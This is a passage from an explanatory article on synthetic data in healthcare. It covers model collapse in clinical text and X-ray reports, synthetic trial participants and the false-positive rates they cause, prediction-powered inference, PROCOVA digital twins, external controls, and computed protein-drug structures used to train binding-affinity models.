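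Better testing could also have exposed the problem earlier. IBM's published studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with doctors, and Norden admitted in one presentation that the studies' design made "negative findings unlikely". IBM later discontinued the product, apparently in 2020 (Telehealth and Telecare Aware, *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall*). In January 2022 it announced the sale of its health data and analytics business to an investment firm (AIwire, *IBM Watson Health Finally Sold by IBM After 11 Months of Rumors*, 2022).

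### How model collapse works

Watson's trainers at least brought in knowledge from outside the computer. A model that learns only from an earlier model's output has no such knowledge to correct its errors, so they can accumulate. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes this result, called model collapse.

Suppose 2 of our hospital's 60 patients have a rare complication. Even a generator that reproduces every rate perfectly can lose it:

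1. The hospital fits the generator and draws 60 synthetic patients. Each has a 2 in 60 chance of the complication, so there is a 13% chance that none of them has it.
2. A university fits a second generator to these synthetic patients alone and draws another 60. If only one patient in the first synthetic group had the complication, the chance of losing it at this step is 36%.
3. Once a group contains nobody with the complication, later generators have no examples of it and can't bring it back.
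4. If researchers repeat the process for long enough, there is a 97% chance that the complication disappears. Otherwise it spreads to every patient.

Drawing more synthetic patients makes such accidents rarer, but it doesn't correct a generator that systematically overproduces typical cases. Suppose each generator produces the complication only 80% as often as it occurred in its training data. After four generations, the complication would be $0.8^4$, or about 41%, as common as in real patients, even if each generation contained a million records.

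Synthetic patients that a hospital generates directly from real records become more dangerous if other people build new generators from them without realising where they came from. AI-written text could spread through medical records in the same way. According to a figure cited by He and colleagues, 31.5% of US hospitals had already brought generative AI into clinical work.

### Medical experiments on model collapse

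He and colleagues trained a series of models to test how such a loop would affect medical data. They trained the first model on real records and had it write synthetic ones. The next model learned only from those synthetic records, and so on for four generations. They started each generation from the same original language model, so that the damage would come from the data and not from repeatedly retraining one model.

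For 790 clinical notes, researchers counted the different medical terms that each generation used. They also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 17 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words.

| Text | Different medical terms | Model's perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 17 |
| Generation 1 | 464 | 81 |
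| Generation 2 | 379 | 214 |
| Generation 3 | 303 | 440 |
| Generation 4 | 222 | 787 |

Rare findings disappeared from some of the output. None of the chest X-ray reports in a sample from generation 4 mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture.

In 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients, terms for the types of glaucoma, which doctors use to choose a treatment, fell by 78.5%. The number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456, but many of the new words had nothing to do with medicine. A simple quality check could have missed this damage because a larger vocabulary looks like greater variety.

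The most worrying experiment used 9,781 chest X-rays. Each generation of models saw the same real images but learned to describe them from the previous generation's reports. The false reassurance rate, or how often a report gave the all-clear when the X-ray showed a serious problem, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. By the fourth generation, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique. The real images didn't protect the models, because the reports they learned from no longer described those images accurately.

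Some of the paper's other figures need caution because they appear inconsistent. The fall in an overall safety score is 70% in the text but 55% in a caption. According to the text, the last generation also found a collapsed lung in 95.2% of images and classified 95.2% as normal. This may be because the software counted "no pneumothorax", meaning no collapsed lung, as a finding of pneumothorax.

In the same study, two doctors corrected 100 AI-written hospital discharge summaries. They rewrote an average of 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, and about 88% by the third and fourth generations. The 57% average shows that the model was weak to begin with. Much of the work on text used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, though the glaucoma experiment used a larger and newer one. Current models would probably write better first drafts, but they could still lose rare findings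 if they learned only from one another's output.

### Keeping real data in the mix

Most of the experiments trained later models on synthetic data alone. Hospitals are likely to face much less harsh conditions, since doctors will keep writing some records and correcting others. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original real data instead of replacing them.

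The example of the rare complication shows why real data help. Let $p$ be its true rate, $p_t$ its rate in the training data at generation $t$, and $r$ the share of real records added each time. If the generator still produces the complication only 80% as often as it should, then:

$$p_{t+1}=r\,p+(1-r)\times0.8\,p_t$$

Without real records, the rate falls towards zero. It settles at 63% of the true rate if a quarter of the records are real, 83% if half are, and 94% if three-quarters are.

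He and colleagues tested the same proportions. Perplexity on real X-ray reports started at about 5.4. The table shows perplexity after four generations and how far the ages of patients in synthetic X-rays had moved from those in real X-rays.

| Share of real data | Perplexity on real reports | Shift in ages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.5 | 10.3 years |
| 25% | 8.2 | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 | 8.6 years |
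| 75% | 6.2 | 7.6 years |

Even a quarter of real data largely preserved the models' ability to predict real reports, but it didn't reduce the errors in age. Without real data, the share of men in the synthetic X-rays also rose from 53.2% to 69.5%, while a half-real mixture kept it at 52.6%. The results for men and women varied between mixtures, so half isn't necessarily the best proportion.

Generating more synthetic data showed no benefit. Perplexity reached 347 when the number of synthetic reports increased from 5,000 to 25,000 over the four generations, compared with 212 when the number stayed constant. The results varied so widely that this difference could be chance.

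Filtering helped more. The team kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports. When a quarter of the data was real, this raised the vocabulary of the generated reports from 43 words to 93, which is still very small. The unfiltered mixture's 43 words were fewer than the 62 produced with no real data. Real data can therefore keep a model good at predicting real text without making its own writing varied.

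### Synthetic trust and underserved patients

People may trust a model more because its training set is large, even when most of the records are synthetic. Koul and colleagues call this "synthetic trust", which they define as unwarranted confidence based on the assumption that synthetic data preserve the clinical validity and diversity of real patients. They apply the argument only to tables of patient records, not to images or text. In one example, they describe generating 1,000 records from ten Native American patients. A reader who saw 1,000 rows might think the data represented the group well, although ten people can't show how much members of the group differ.

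Koul and colleagues suggest measuring whether trust is justified. Their illustrative thresholds allow synthetic data to differ from the real distribution by no more than 10%, and a model's sensitivity to fall by no more than 5% in under-represented groups. They give no experiments to support these thresholds. The second would be impossible to check in the group of ten, because one missed diagnosis lowers the sensitivity by at least ten percentage points.

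Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, objects more broadly that synthetic data can make an unrepresentative dataset look fair. Suppose people from deprived areas make up 15% of a population but only 0.5% of a dataset. A researcher could generate more records for them until the proportions looked right, but those records would rely heavily on what the generator had learned from better-off patients. The apparent balance could reduce the pressure to recruit the people the dataset had left out. Baggio also worries that generators will amplify existing discrimination, and that their methods are too opaque for anyone to notice.

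Baggio acknowledges that a generator's opacity also prevents anyone from confirming that the bias has grown, but she replies that this uncertainty is itself an ethical problem. That is a fair reason for caution, but researchers can test whether a generator causes harm without understanding how it works. They can train a model with and without the synthetic patients and compare its errors on real people from the group. They would need to recruit some of those people for the test, which supports Baggio's view that synthetic data can't replace recruitment.

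Synthetic data cannot correct a dataset that measures the wrong thing. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program used predicted costs as a proxy for illness, but health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Adding synthetic Black patients with the same kind of cost data would not have helped, because their costs would also have understated how ill they were.

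Some evidence suggests that generating patients from under-represented groups can narrow gaps between groups where the labels are sound. Ktena and colleagues reduced the difference in accuracy between the sexes by balancing their synthetic images. Juwara, El-Hussuna and El Emam (2024) tested the idea on tabular data in *An evaluation of synthetic data augmentation for mitigating covariate bias in health data*. They removed some members of a group from health datasets, used sequential decision trees to generate replacements, and compared the results with those from the complete data. This method came closer to the correct results than the alternatives, including resampling, when up to half of the group was missing, but it had no clear advantage when 80% or more was missing.

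In Baggio's example, about 97% of the people from deprived areas are missing, so the method probably wouldn't help much. If researchers recruited enough of them to make up about 8% of the dataset, only half would be missing, and generating the rest would be much more likely to work.

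## Adding synthetic participants to clinical trials

About a quarter of clinical trials stop early, most often because they can't recruit enough people, according to figures collected in *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models*. Among cancer trials in adults, 20% to 50% stop before completion or miss their recruitment goals. Participants in these trials have accepted the side effects of an experimental treatment, but the trial may have too little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) to show whether the treatment works.

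In that paper, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) propose filling the empty places with generated participants. Researchers would fit a generator to data from the people who did enrol, generate the rest, and analyse everyone together. According to its slides, the team, based at the Electronic Health Information Laboratory in Ottawa, also hopes that companies could plan smaller trials from the start and that rare-disease trials could report sooner. The idea is attractive because cancer drug trials cost a median of about $100,000 per participant.

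### A test on nine breast cancer trials

The team tested the idea on nine breast cancer trials that had recruited everyone they needed. The smallest had 50 participants and the largest 7,576. One trial had tested two treatments, so there were ten datasets. For each, the team did the following:

1. Remove the last 10% to 50% of participants to join, as if recruitment had failed.
2. Fit a generator to the remaining participants.
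3. Generate enough participants to restore the trial's original size, and do this ten times.
4. Repeat the published analysis on each of the ten augmented datasets and combine the results.
5. Compare the combined result with that of the full trial.

The main measure was decision agreement, meaning that the augmented and full trials showed effects in the same direction and with the same statistical significance. With up to 40% of participants removed, sequential decision trees achieved decision agreement in 88% to 100% of analyses, and their estimates always fell within the full trial's 95% confidence interval. Plain resampling, which replaces the removed participants with copies of real ones, achieved decision agreement in 78% to 89% of analyses.

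The difference between the two methods is smaller than the percentages suggest. One of the ten analyses only described patients, so only nine could agree or disagree. The tree program could not run on fewer than 50 people, so the team left the smallest trial out of the trees' score, leaving eight. The trees' 88% to 100% therefore corresponds to 7 or 8 analyses out of 8, and resampling's 78% to 89% to 7 or 8 out of 9.

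Copies of real participants contain no new information about the treatment, so if they do nearly as well as generated participants, the generator probably isn't adding much. The paper's results for the cut-down trials with no participants added also suggest this. These trials agreed with the full trials in 8 of 9 analyses after the team removed 20% of participants, and in 7 of 9 after it removed half. In the eight analyses that the trees could handle, the cut-down trials agreed with the full trials in seven (88%) after either cut.

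Agreement was easy to achieve because eight of the nine full trials had found no significant effect, and a smaller trial is even less likely to find one. The only full trial with a significant result compared the anti-nausea drug olanzapine with placebo in 218 people. After the team removed half of them, the result was no longer significant. Adding synthetic participants generated by sequential trees kept the result significant with up to 40% of the real participants removed. Resampling, which simply copies the remaining participants, did so with up to 30% removed. The evidence that synthetic participants can restore a significant result therefore comes from one trial, in which resampling worked almost as well.

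### Why agreement with the full trial isn't enough

If a drug does nothing, about one full trial in 20 will still show a significant effect by chance, and an augmented trial that reproduced this false positive would count as a success.

The two results being compared also share most of their participants. El Kababji and colleagues say that, if augmentation caused no bias, its estimate should fall within the full trial's confidence interval 83% of the time. That figure applies to two independent studies of the same size. When 60% of the participants are the same, it rises to about 98% by simple calculation, so the perfect score in the breast cancer trials is unsurprising.

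A team whose trial has actually failed has no full trial to compare with, so it can't check whether the synthetic participants helped. Kulynych and colleagues also point out that a trial's careful rules for whom to include and how to analyse the results lose their meaning once the dataset includes people who never took part.

El Kababji and colleagues acknowledge that trials that fail to recruit enough participants may differ from those that succeed. They also checked whether the treatment effect drifted during recruitment, since a generator fitted to early participants would not reproduce such a change. They found no drift, though it could easily have gone undetected in the smaller trials. They didn't study side effects, which are often too rare for a generator to learn from.

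### Where the extra false positives come from

Suppose a trial planned to enrol 100 people in each arm but recruited only 60. The outcome is a symptom score with a standard deviation of 10, and the drug has no effect. The researchers generate 40 synthetic participants per arm, using a generator centred on that arm's observed mean, and treat all 100 as real.

Let $\bar{Y}$ be the mean of the 60 real people in one arm. It varies from trial to trial with a variance of $10^2/60=1.67$. The mean of the 40 synthetic people is $\bar{Y}$ plus a new random error $e$, whose variance is $10^2/40=2.5$. The mean of all 100 is then:

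$$0.6\,\bar{Y}+0.4\,(\bar{Y}+e)=\bar{Y}+0.4\,e$$

Its variance is $1.67+0.4^2\times2.5=2.07$. But the statistical software assumes 100 independent people and calculates $10^2/100=1$.

The estimated effect is the difference between the two arms, so both variances double. The true variance is 4.13, for a standard error of 2.03, but the software calculates a variance of 2 and a standard error of 1.41. It calls the effect significant if the difference exceeds $1.96\times1.41=2.77$ points, which is only 1.36 true standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference that large about 17% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

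Adding synthetic participants also makes the estimate itself less precise, even though the augmented trial looks more precise than the real one. With only the 60 real people per arm, the standard error would have been 1.83. The synthetic participants raise it to 2.03 because they add random error and no information.

A generator can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a decision tree detects no clear difference between the arms and merges them, so all the synthetic participants' outcomes centre on the same mean. The false-positive rate then stays near 5%. But if the drug works, its estimated effect will be 40% too small on average, and the trial will be less likely to detect it than if the researchers had added no synthetic participants.

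Experiments with real generators have found similar problems. In *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints*, Chassat, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) simulated trials that measured how long patients survived, with 300 people per arm, and replaced the control arm with synthetic patients. False-positive rates were too high for every generator, including those whose output closely resembled the real data. The team then generated 200 control arms for each trial and kept the one whose survival curve best matched the real controls. This lowered the false-positive rate, but it was still somewhat too high when the team expanded 100 or 200 real controls into 300 synthetic ones, and it was worse with 100.

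Better matching can't fully solve this. If 300 synthetic controls matched 100 real ones perfectly, they would also reproduce any way in which those 100 were unrepresentative by chance, and the false-positive rate would again be about 17%. Chassat and colleagues regard the increase in power in some of their experiments as a genuine benefit of augmentation. But a test that gives positive results too readily will also detect more real effects, so higher power is weak evidence of a benefit unless the false-positive rate is controlled.

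*Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effects from original RCTs* (Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues, 2025) used two real stroke trials, neither of which had found a significant effect. The researchers drew 1,000 control patients at random from the larger trial, which had 19,435 patients, and generated the rest of the control arm with a variational autoencoder. In 1,000 repetitions, the treatment appeared to significantly reduce death or disability 568 times and to significantly increase them 76 times. The same trial could therefore have supported opposite conclusions, depending on which control patients enrolled first.

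These figures aren't false-positive rates, because the treatment may have had a small real effect. Fernandes and colleagues also point out that the original result was close to significance, so a small change could make it significant. In the smaller trial, when half of the controls were real, only 5% to 9% of the augmented results were significant.

### Combining several synthetic datasets

Statisticians have long known that made-up values add uncertainty. Their usual remedy is to generate several datasets, analyse each one, and use the differences between the results to widen the confidence interval. El Kababji and colleagues did this with ten datasets and a rule that Reiter published in 2003. Nombo and Charest (2024), in *Inference With Combining Rules From Multiple Differentially Private Synthetic Datasets*, give the formula:

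$$T_p=\bar{u}+\frac{b}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of datasets, $\bar{u}$ is the average of the variances that the software reports for the datasets, and $b$ is the variance of the estimates between datasets. The term $\bar{u}$ is supposed to represent the uncertainty from having a limited number of real people, and $b/m$ the uncertainty added by generating data.

In the example, $\bar{u}$ is 2, $b$ is 0.8 and $m$ is 10, so the rule gives a variance of 2.08. The true variance of the averaged estimate is 3.41. Averaging ten datasets removes most of the random error from the synthetic participants, but $\bar{u}$ is still calculated as if each arm had 100 real people, when it had only 60. *On integrating the number of synthetic data sets m* (2022) explains that the rule implicitly assumes each synthetic dataset is the same size as the real one. Augmentation violates this assumption because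 it makes the dataset larger.

The table shows the resulting false-positive rates for trials with 100 people per arm, again with generators that reproduce each arm's mean.

| Share of synthetic participants | One dataset, everyone treated as real | Ten datasets, combined with Reiter's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 40% | 17% | 13% |
| 50% | 22% | 16% |

The breast cancer study's rule therefore helps but doesn't restore the 5% rate. The study couldn't have detected this problem because it compared augmented trials only with full trials, not with a known truth.

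An older rule, which Donald Rubin devised for missing data, does better. *Data fusion for predicting long-term program impacts* (2022) sets it beside Reiter's:

$$T_{mi}=\bar{u}+\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)b$$

This rule works only if the synthetic datasets reflect the uncertainty in the generator's estimate of each arm's mean. Before creating each dataset, the generator has to draw a new plausible mean for each arm instead of reusing the observed one. The datasets then differ more from one another. In the example, $b$ rises to 1.33 and the total variance to 3.47, which is about right, and the false-positive rate returns to roughly 5%.

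But the standard error is then 1.86, slightly larger than the 1.83 from the real participants alone, so the 80 synthetic participants add no precision once the researchers account properly for the uncertainty. El Kababji and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier work on fully synthetic data, generating extra records also didn't increase power after the correction.

Even Rubin's rule can overestimate or underestimate the variance if the model that fills in the data and the model that analyses them make incompatible assumptions (*Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching*, 2026). The rule is also poorly suited to a neural network that has no reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

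A generator with outside knowledge could in principle add information to a trial. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested this with language models in two trials of interventions to increase vaccination. The researchers trained a model further on related studies and a small pilot of the trial itself. It predicted the vaccination rate in most arms fairly well. But trials measure differences between arms, and the model's estimates of those differences largely repeated the pilot's results, including their random errors. Across eight comparisons, its errors were not statistically different from those of forecasts made without a model.

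Researchers can still use generated participants to plan a trial, for example by simulating it at several sizes to see how many people it needs. *Incorporating Missingness in a Framework for Generating Realistic Synthetic Randomized Controlled Trial* (2025) recommends its generator for this kind of planning but advises against using the output to estimate a treatment's effect.

### Prediction-powered inference

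Researchers can use a model's predictions safely if they measure the model's errors on real outcomes and correct for them. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general way of doing this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. Suppose $n$ patients have a measured outcome $Y$, and another $N$ real patients from the same population have only baseline records $\tilde{X}$, such as age and blood tests. A model $f$, trained on other data, predicts the outcome from such records. The estimate of the average outcome is:

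$$\hat{\theta}_{PP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde{X}_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-f(X_i)\bigr)$$

The first part is the average prediction for the $N$ patients without a measured outcome. The second is the model's average error on the $n$ patients with one. If every prediction is 5 points too high, the first part is 5 points too high and the second is 5 points too low, so the mistake cancels out.

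The variance of the estimate is:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

Suppose 60 patients have measured outcomes, 600 have only baseline records, and the standard deviation is again 10. If the model explains half of the variation in outcomes, the variance of the estimate is 50/600 + 50/60 = 0.92, compared with 100/60 = 1.67 for the 60 patients alone. The estimate is as precise as if researchers had measured about 109 patients. If the predictions vary just as much but are unrelated to the outcomes, the variance rises to 2.58, and the confidence interval is wider but still valid. A later version, PPI++, avoids most of this loss of precision by giving poor predictions less weight.

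The gain comes from the 600 real people and from what the model learned elsewhere. A trial that has failed to recruit usually has neither a large group of similar patients nor a good model. Kulynych and colleagues add that the method works only for some kinds of estimate, such as means, quantiles and certain regressions, and that researchers have only recently begun to work out guarantees for wholly synthetic records. They cite Poulet and colleagues (2025), who applied the method to predicted outcomes in clinical trials and gained statistical power without losing validity. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe a related method, SynSurr, which predicts an outcome for everyone in a study and analyses the predictions jointly with the measured outcomes. Its estimates remain unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong.

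### Digital twins and PROCOVA

A randomised trial can also use predictions to correct for chance differences between its arms. The best-known method is PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment, from the US company Unlearn. Schuler and colleagues described it in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on past patients who received a placebo or the usual treatment.
2. Use each new participant's baseline measurements to predict how they would fare without the experimental drug. This prediction is the participant's digital twin.
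3. Assign participants to the drug or the control group at random, and run the trial as usual.
4. Include the prediction in the regression that estimates the drug's effect.

The regression is:

$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1T_i+\beta_2M_i+\varepsilon_i$$

$Y_i$ is the participant's outcome, $T_i$ is 1 for the drug and 0 for the control, and $M_i$ is the twin's predicted outcome. The drug's estimated effect is $\beta_1$, which works out as:

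$$\hat{\beta}_1=(\bar{Y}_T-\bar{Y}_C)-\hat{\beta}_2(\bar{M}_T-\bar{M}_C)$$

Suppose the drug group ends up 4 points better than the control group, but the twins predicted that it would be 2 points better even without the drug, because healthier people were assigned to it by chance. If $\hat{\beta}_2$ is 1, the estimated effect is 2 points.

Randomisation protects this estimate from a bad model. If the model predicts everyone's score 20 points too high, the error is the same in both groups and cancels out when they are compared. If its predictions are unrelated to the actual scores, $\hat{\beta}_2$ will be close to zero and the result will be almost the same as without them. Because researchers make the predictions from baseline data and assign treatment at random, the model can't systematically favour either group. The twins also never count as participants, so a trial with 120 people is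 still analysed as a trial with 120.

The reduction in sample size depends on the correlation $r$ between the predictions and the outcomes. Adjusting for the predictions multiplies the variance of the treatment-effect estimate by roughly $1-r^2$, so the trial needs that fraction of its original participants for the same power. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the sample size by 9%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25%. Schuler and colleagues estimated that realistic models could reduce it by 10% to 30%.

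Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the correlations by reanalysing a completed Alzheimer's trial. For changes in cognitive scores over 96 weeks, they found correlations of 0.30 to 0.39 after allowing for other baseline measurements. With correlations of that size, the trial would have needed about 9% to 15% fewer participants in total, or 17% to 26% fewer in the control group if the whole saving came from there. For an average Phase 3 trial of 630 people, a 15% saving is about 95 people. This is useful, but far less than the 40% that El Kababji's team hoped to replace. The saving was calculated from a full-sized trial, and no one has yet confirmed it by running a smaller trial alongside a full-sized one.

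Regulators have accepted PROCOVA because it is a form of a well-understood technique. Statisticians have long adjusted trial results for baseline measurements such as age or disease severity, and the twin's prediction is one more baseline measurement. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, issued a favourable opinion on using the method in Phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as test scores. The FDA's 2023 guidance on baseline adjustment allows trials to adjust for measurements chosen in advance, and Unlearn says the agency has confirmed that PROCOVA is consistent with it. Neither agency's position covers generated participants.

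A smaller trial also collects less information about side effects, however good the digital twins are. The method works best where there is plenty of past trial data to train on, which is also where it is least needed. In Alzheimer's trials, for example, thousands of people have taken a placebo. For our hospital's metabolic disease, there may be no past trial at all, and a simple adjustment for each patient's enzyme level at the start might then work as well as any digital twin.

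### Real patients from outside the trial

In a rare-disease trial, researchers may want to give the new drug to every participant and compare them with an external control arm. That arm adds information because it consists of real patients with the disease whose outcomes were recorded.

Comparing treated patients with untreated patients from outside the trial can be convincing when a disease takes a predictable course and the drug has a large effect. One example is CLN2 disease, a rare inherited brain disorder in which children lose the ability to walk and talk. Schulz and colleagues (2018) gave the drug cerliponase alfa to 23 children and compared them with 42 untreated children from a disease registry. On a six-point scale of movement and language, the treated children lost an average of 0.27 points every 48 weeks, while the untreated children lost 2.12. Differences between the two groups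 could hardly explain such a large gap. The FDA approved the drug in 2017 based on a similar comparison.

External controls have also given roughly the right answer for a smaller effect. Gökbuget and colleagues (2016) compared leukaemia patients who took the drug blinatumomab with similar patients from earlier records. Median survival was 6.1 months with the drug and 3.3 months without it. A randomised trial published the next year found 7.7 and 4.0 months.

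But external controls have a poor record overall. In 1982, Sacks, Chalmers and Smith compared studies that had tested the same treatments against either past patients or randomised controls. The treatment appeared to work in 79% of the studies with past patients but in only 20% of the randomised trials, mainly because the past patients had done worse than the randomised controls, which made the new treatments look better.

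El Kababji and colleagues list several ways this can happen. Medical care may have improved since the external patients were treated, their doctors may have measured the outcome differently, or the patients may have been sicker to begin with. Researchers can match patients only on what was recorded, such as age and severity. If some treated patients have no good match, the researchers may have to drop them, which is a serious loss when there are few to start with. External controls also don't help a trial that can't find enough people to take the drug.

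Adding more external patients doesn't remove this kind of error. Suppose 60 people take a useless drug, and 1,000 external controls score an average of 3 points worse because they received older care. If the standard deviation is 10, the standard error of the difference is 1.33, and the gap will look statistically significant about 62% of the time. With 10,000 external controls, it would look significant slightly more often.

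Our hospital could give the drug to all 60 of its patients and use the 30 at the clinic abroad as controls. With the same standard deviation, the standard error would be 2.2 points, compared with 2.6 if the hospital randomly assigned 30 of its own patients to each group. This design gives up randomisation for a small gain in precision, which a difference of one or two points between the two clinics' patients would outweigh. If the clinic abroad is willing to take part, randomising all 90 patients within their own clinics would be better and would lower the standard error to 2.1. An external control arm makes more sense if parents or doctors refuse to let anyone go untreated, or if the disease is so severe and predictable that a working drug's effect would be obvious.

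## Computed protein–drug structures as training data

Suppose the chemist looking for a drug for our hospital's 60 patients wants a model that predicts how strongly each candidate molecule binds to the overactive enzyme. This strength, called binding affinity, depends on how the molecule fits into the protein, so many such models take as input the 3D structure of the two together, called a complex. Training these models requires both the structure and the measured affinity of each complex.

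Few complexes have both an experimental structure and a measured affinity. The widely used PDBbind dataset contains fewer than 20,000 that do, according to *GatorAffinity* (2025). Databases of laboratory tests contain measurements for more than a million other pairs of proteins and molecules whose joint structure nobody has determined. To determine one, researchers often have to grow a crystal of the protein with the molecule inside it and locate the atoms from how the crystal scatters X-rays. This can take months and may fail. Computing the structures would be much faster.

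### From a measurement to a training example

The largest public collection of computed complexes with measured potencies is SAIR, the Structurally Augmented IC50 Repository, from the company SandboxAQ. Lemos, Beckwith and colleagues, in *SAIR*, describe how they built it. Including the training that follows, the process works like this:

1. Take a real measurement from ChEMBL or a similar database, BindingDB. Suppose a molecule halves an enzyme's activity at a concentration of 100 nanomolar. Researchers convert this to $\text{pIC}_{50}=-\log_{10}(\text{IC}_{50})$, with the concentration in moles per litre, which gives 7. A molecule ten times as potent would score 8.
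2. Look up the protein's sequence of amino acids and the molecule's chemical formula.
3. Give both to a co-folding model, an AI model that predicts the joint structure of a protein and a molecule. SAIR's developers used Boltz-1x, an open diffusion model similar to AlphaFold 3 that starts with the atoms in random positions. They generated five structures for each pair.
4. Check the structures and discard doubtful ones.
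5. Train an affinity model to predict the 7 from the structure.

The affinity value of 7 was measured in a laboratory, and only the structure was computed. If the structure is wrong, the model may link the correct affinity to the wrong structural features. A synthetic patient's diagnosis, by contrast, usually comes from the same generator as the rest of the record. Because its affinities are measured, SAIR can give an affinity model a million more measurements than PDBbind can.

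Those measurements also have faults. The team used each protein's standard sequence, even when a laboratory had tested a shortened or altered version. It treated every protein as a single chain, although many work in pairs or larger groups. The team also left out results reported only as a limit, such as "above 10 micromolar". Chemists often report inactive molecules this way, so SAIR probably has too few clear examples of molecules that don't bind.

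### What SAIR and GatorAffinity found

SAIR contains five structures for each of 1,048,857 pairs, or 5,244,285 in total. They cover 5,149 proteins, of which 2,150 appear to have no experimental structure. The team checked the structures with PoseBusters, a program that tests for physical faults such as abnormal bond lengths, overlapping atoms and badly strained molecules. About 97% of the structures passed, and all five failed for 0.53% of pairs. The dataset includes the failures, so users have to do step 4 themselves.

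Lemos and colleagues then tried existing scoring methods on the computed structures. Two were traditional formulas, and two were neural networks trained on experimental structures. The networks did better, but none of the methods predicted the measured potencies well. Their correlations were comparable to that of ipTM, a measure of Boltz-1x's confidence in the contact between protein and molecule, which wasn't designed to predict affinity. The rank correlation between ipTM and potency was 0.27. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, ranking by ipTM would identify the more potent of two molecules about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

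The team suggests that networks trained on experimental structures need further training on computed ones. That is plausible, but even a perfect scoring method would do badly if many of the computed structures were wrong or the laboratories' measurements disagreed. Wrong structures seem to be part of the problem, because almost every method improved when the team kept only structures with a Boltz-1x confidence above 0.8.

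GatorAffinity was first trained on computed structures. Boltz-1 was used to predict more than 450,000 of these, for complexes with measured $K_d$ or $K_i$ values, which describe binding more directly than an IC50. The million structures in SAIR were added to them. The model was then refined on experimental structures from PDBbind. It significantly outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark designed to keep test complexes from leaking into the training data.

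Training on the accurate structures last makes sense because they can correct what the model learned from the rough ones. But the higher score doesn't show how much the computed structures helped. A model trained on a million and a half extra measurements could learn which kinds of molecule tend to be potent even if every computed structure were useless.

### Seven times as much data for no gain

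*Can AI-Predicted Complexes Teach Machine Learning to Compute Drug Binding Affinity?* (Hsu, Grevtsev and colleagues, 2025) examines the quality of the structures directly, beginning with BindingNet, an older kind of synthetic dataset. BindingNet's developers take an experimental complex from PDBbind, find a similar molecule in ChEMBL that a laboratory has tested on the same protein, and lay the new molecule over the old one. This assumes that similar molecules bind in the same way, which isn't always true. The first version of BindingNet has about 70,000 complexes. The second accepts less similar molecules and has about 700,000.

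To judge whether a computed molecule is in the right place, researchers usually measure its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the experimental position:

$$\text{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-y_i\rVert^2}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the computed and experimental positions of atom $i$, and $n$ is the number of atoms. A common limit is 2 ångströms (Å), slightly longer than a bond between two carbon atoms.

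Hsu and colleagues trained the affinity model AEV-PLIG, one of the two networks in the SAIR test, on HiQBind, a carefully cleaned set of experimental structures. Adding the first version of BindingNet to the training set substantially improved the model's predictions on a separate benchmark. Adding the second version made the training set more than seven times larger but brought no noticeable further gain.

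The team then divided the BindingNet complexes by a confidence score and trained on increasingly large samples from each group. In the last column of the table, 1 would mean that a larger sample always gave better predictions, and −1 that it always gave worse ones.

| Confidence in the structure | Molecules placed within 2 Å | Link between sample size and performance |
|---|---|---|
| High | 73% | 0.80 |
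| Moderate | 33% | 0.11 |
| Low | 16% | −0.20 |

More data helped only when most of the structures were right. The typical complex is in the high-confidence group in the first version of BindingNet and in the moderate-confidence group in the second. A simpler affinity model that uses little information about 3D shape did not improve with either version.

In a second experiment, the team replaced HiQBind's experimental structures with Boltz-1x predictions and kept the measured affinities. Models trained on the predictions estimated affinity about as well as models trained on the real structures, with no statistically significant difference. This held whether the training set included all the predictions, only those with a confidence above 0.9, or only those that closely matched the experimental structures. The full set of predictions was 74% larger than the set of close matches, but training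 on it didn't improve the results. The low quality of the extra predictions may not be the whole reason, because the full set of experimental structures had no clear advantage either. The extra complexes may have added little useful information.

Boltz-1 was also trained on HiQBind, so the model was partly reproducing structures from its training data. The experiment shows that good copies can replace the originals, but not that Boltz-1x can supply equally good structures for the million pairs that have none.

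Hsu and colleagues used Boltz-1x to predict complexes published after its training data ended. Accuracy fell as the complexes became less similar to the training data, but was still about 80% for those with a similarity of 60% to 80%. The team therefore recommends keeping proteins with a single chain, a confidence above 0.9 and a similarity above 60%. The similarity rule is hard to apply because the measure compares the molecule's true position with positions in the training data, and the true position is unknown when the structure is missing. A chemist would have to use the predicted position instead, which could be wrong.

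The models also differed markedly in virtual screening, which means picking the few molecules that bind out of a large collection. Hsu and colleagues suspect that small, systematic errors in the computed structures make it harder to tell binders from non-binders, even though they don't affect the ranking of molecules that do bind. This is a serious limitation for our chemist, who would start with thousands of untested molecules.

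### When nobody has measured the binding

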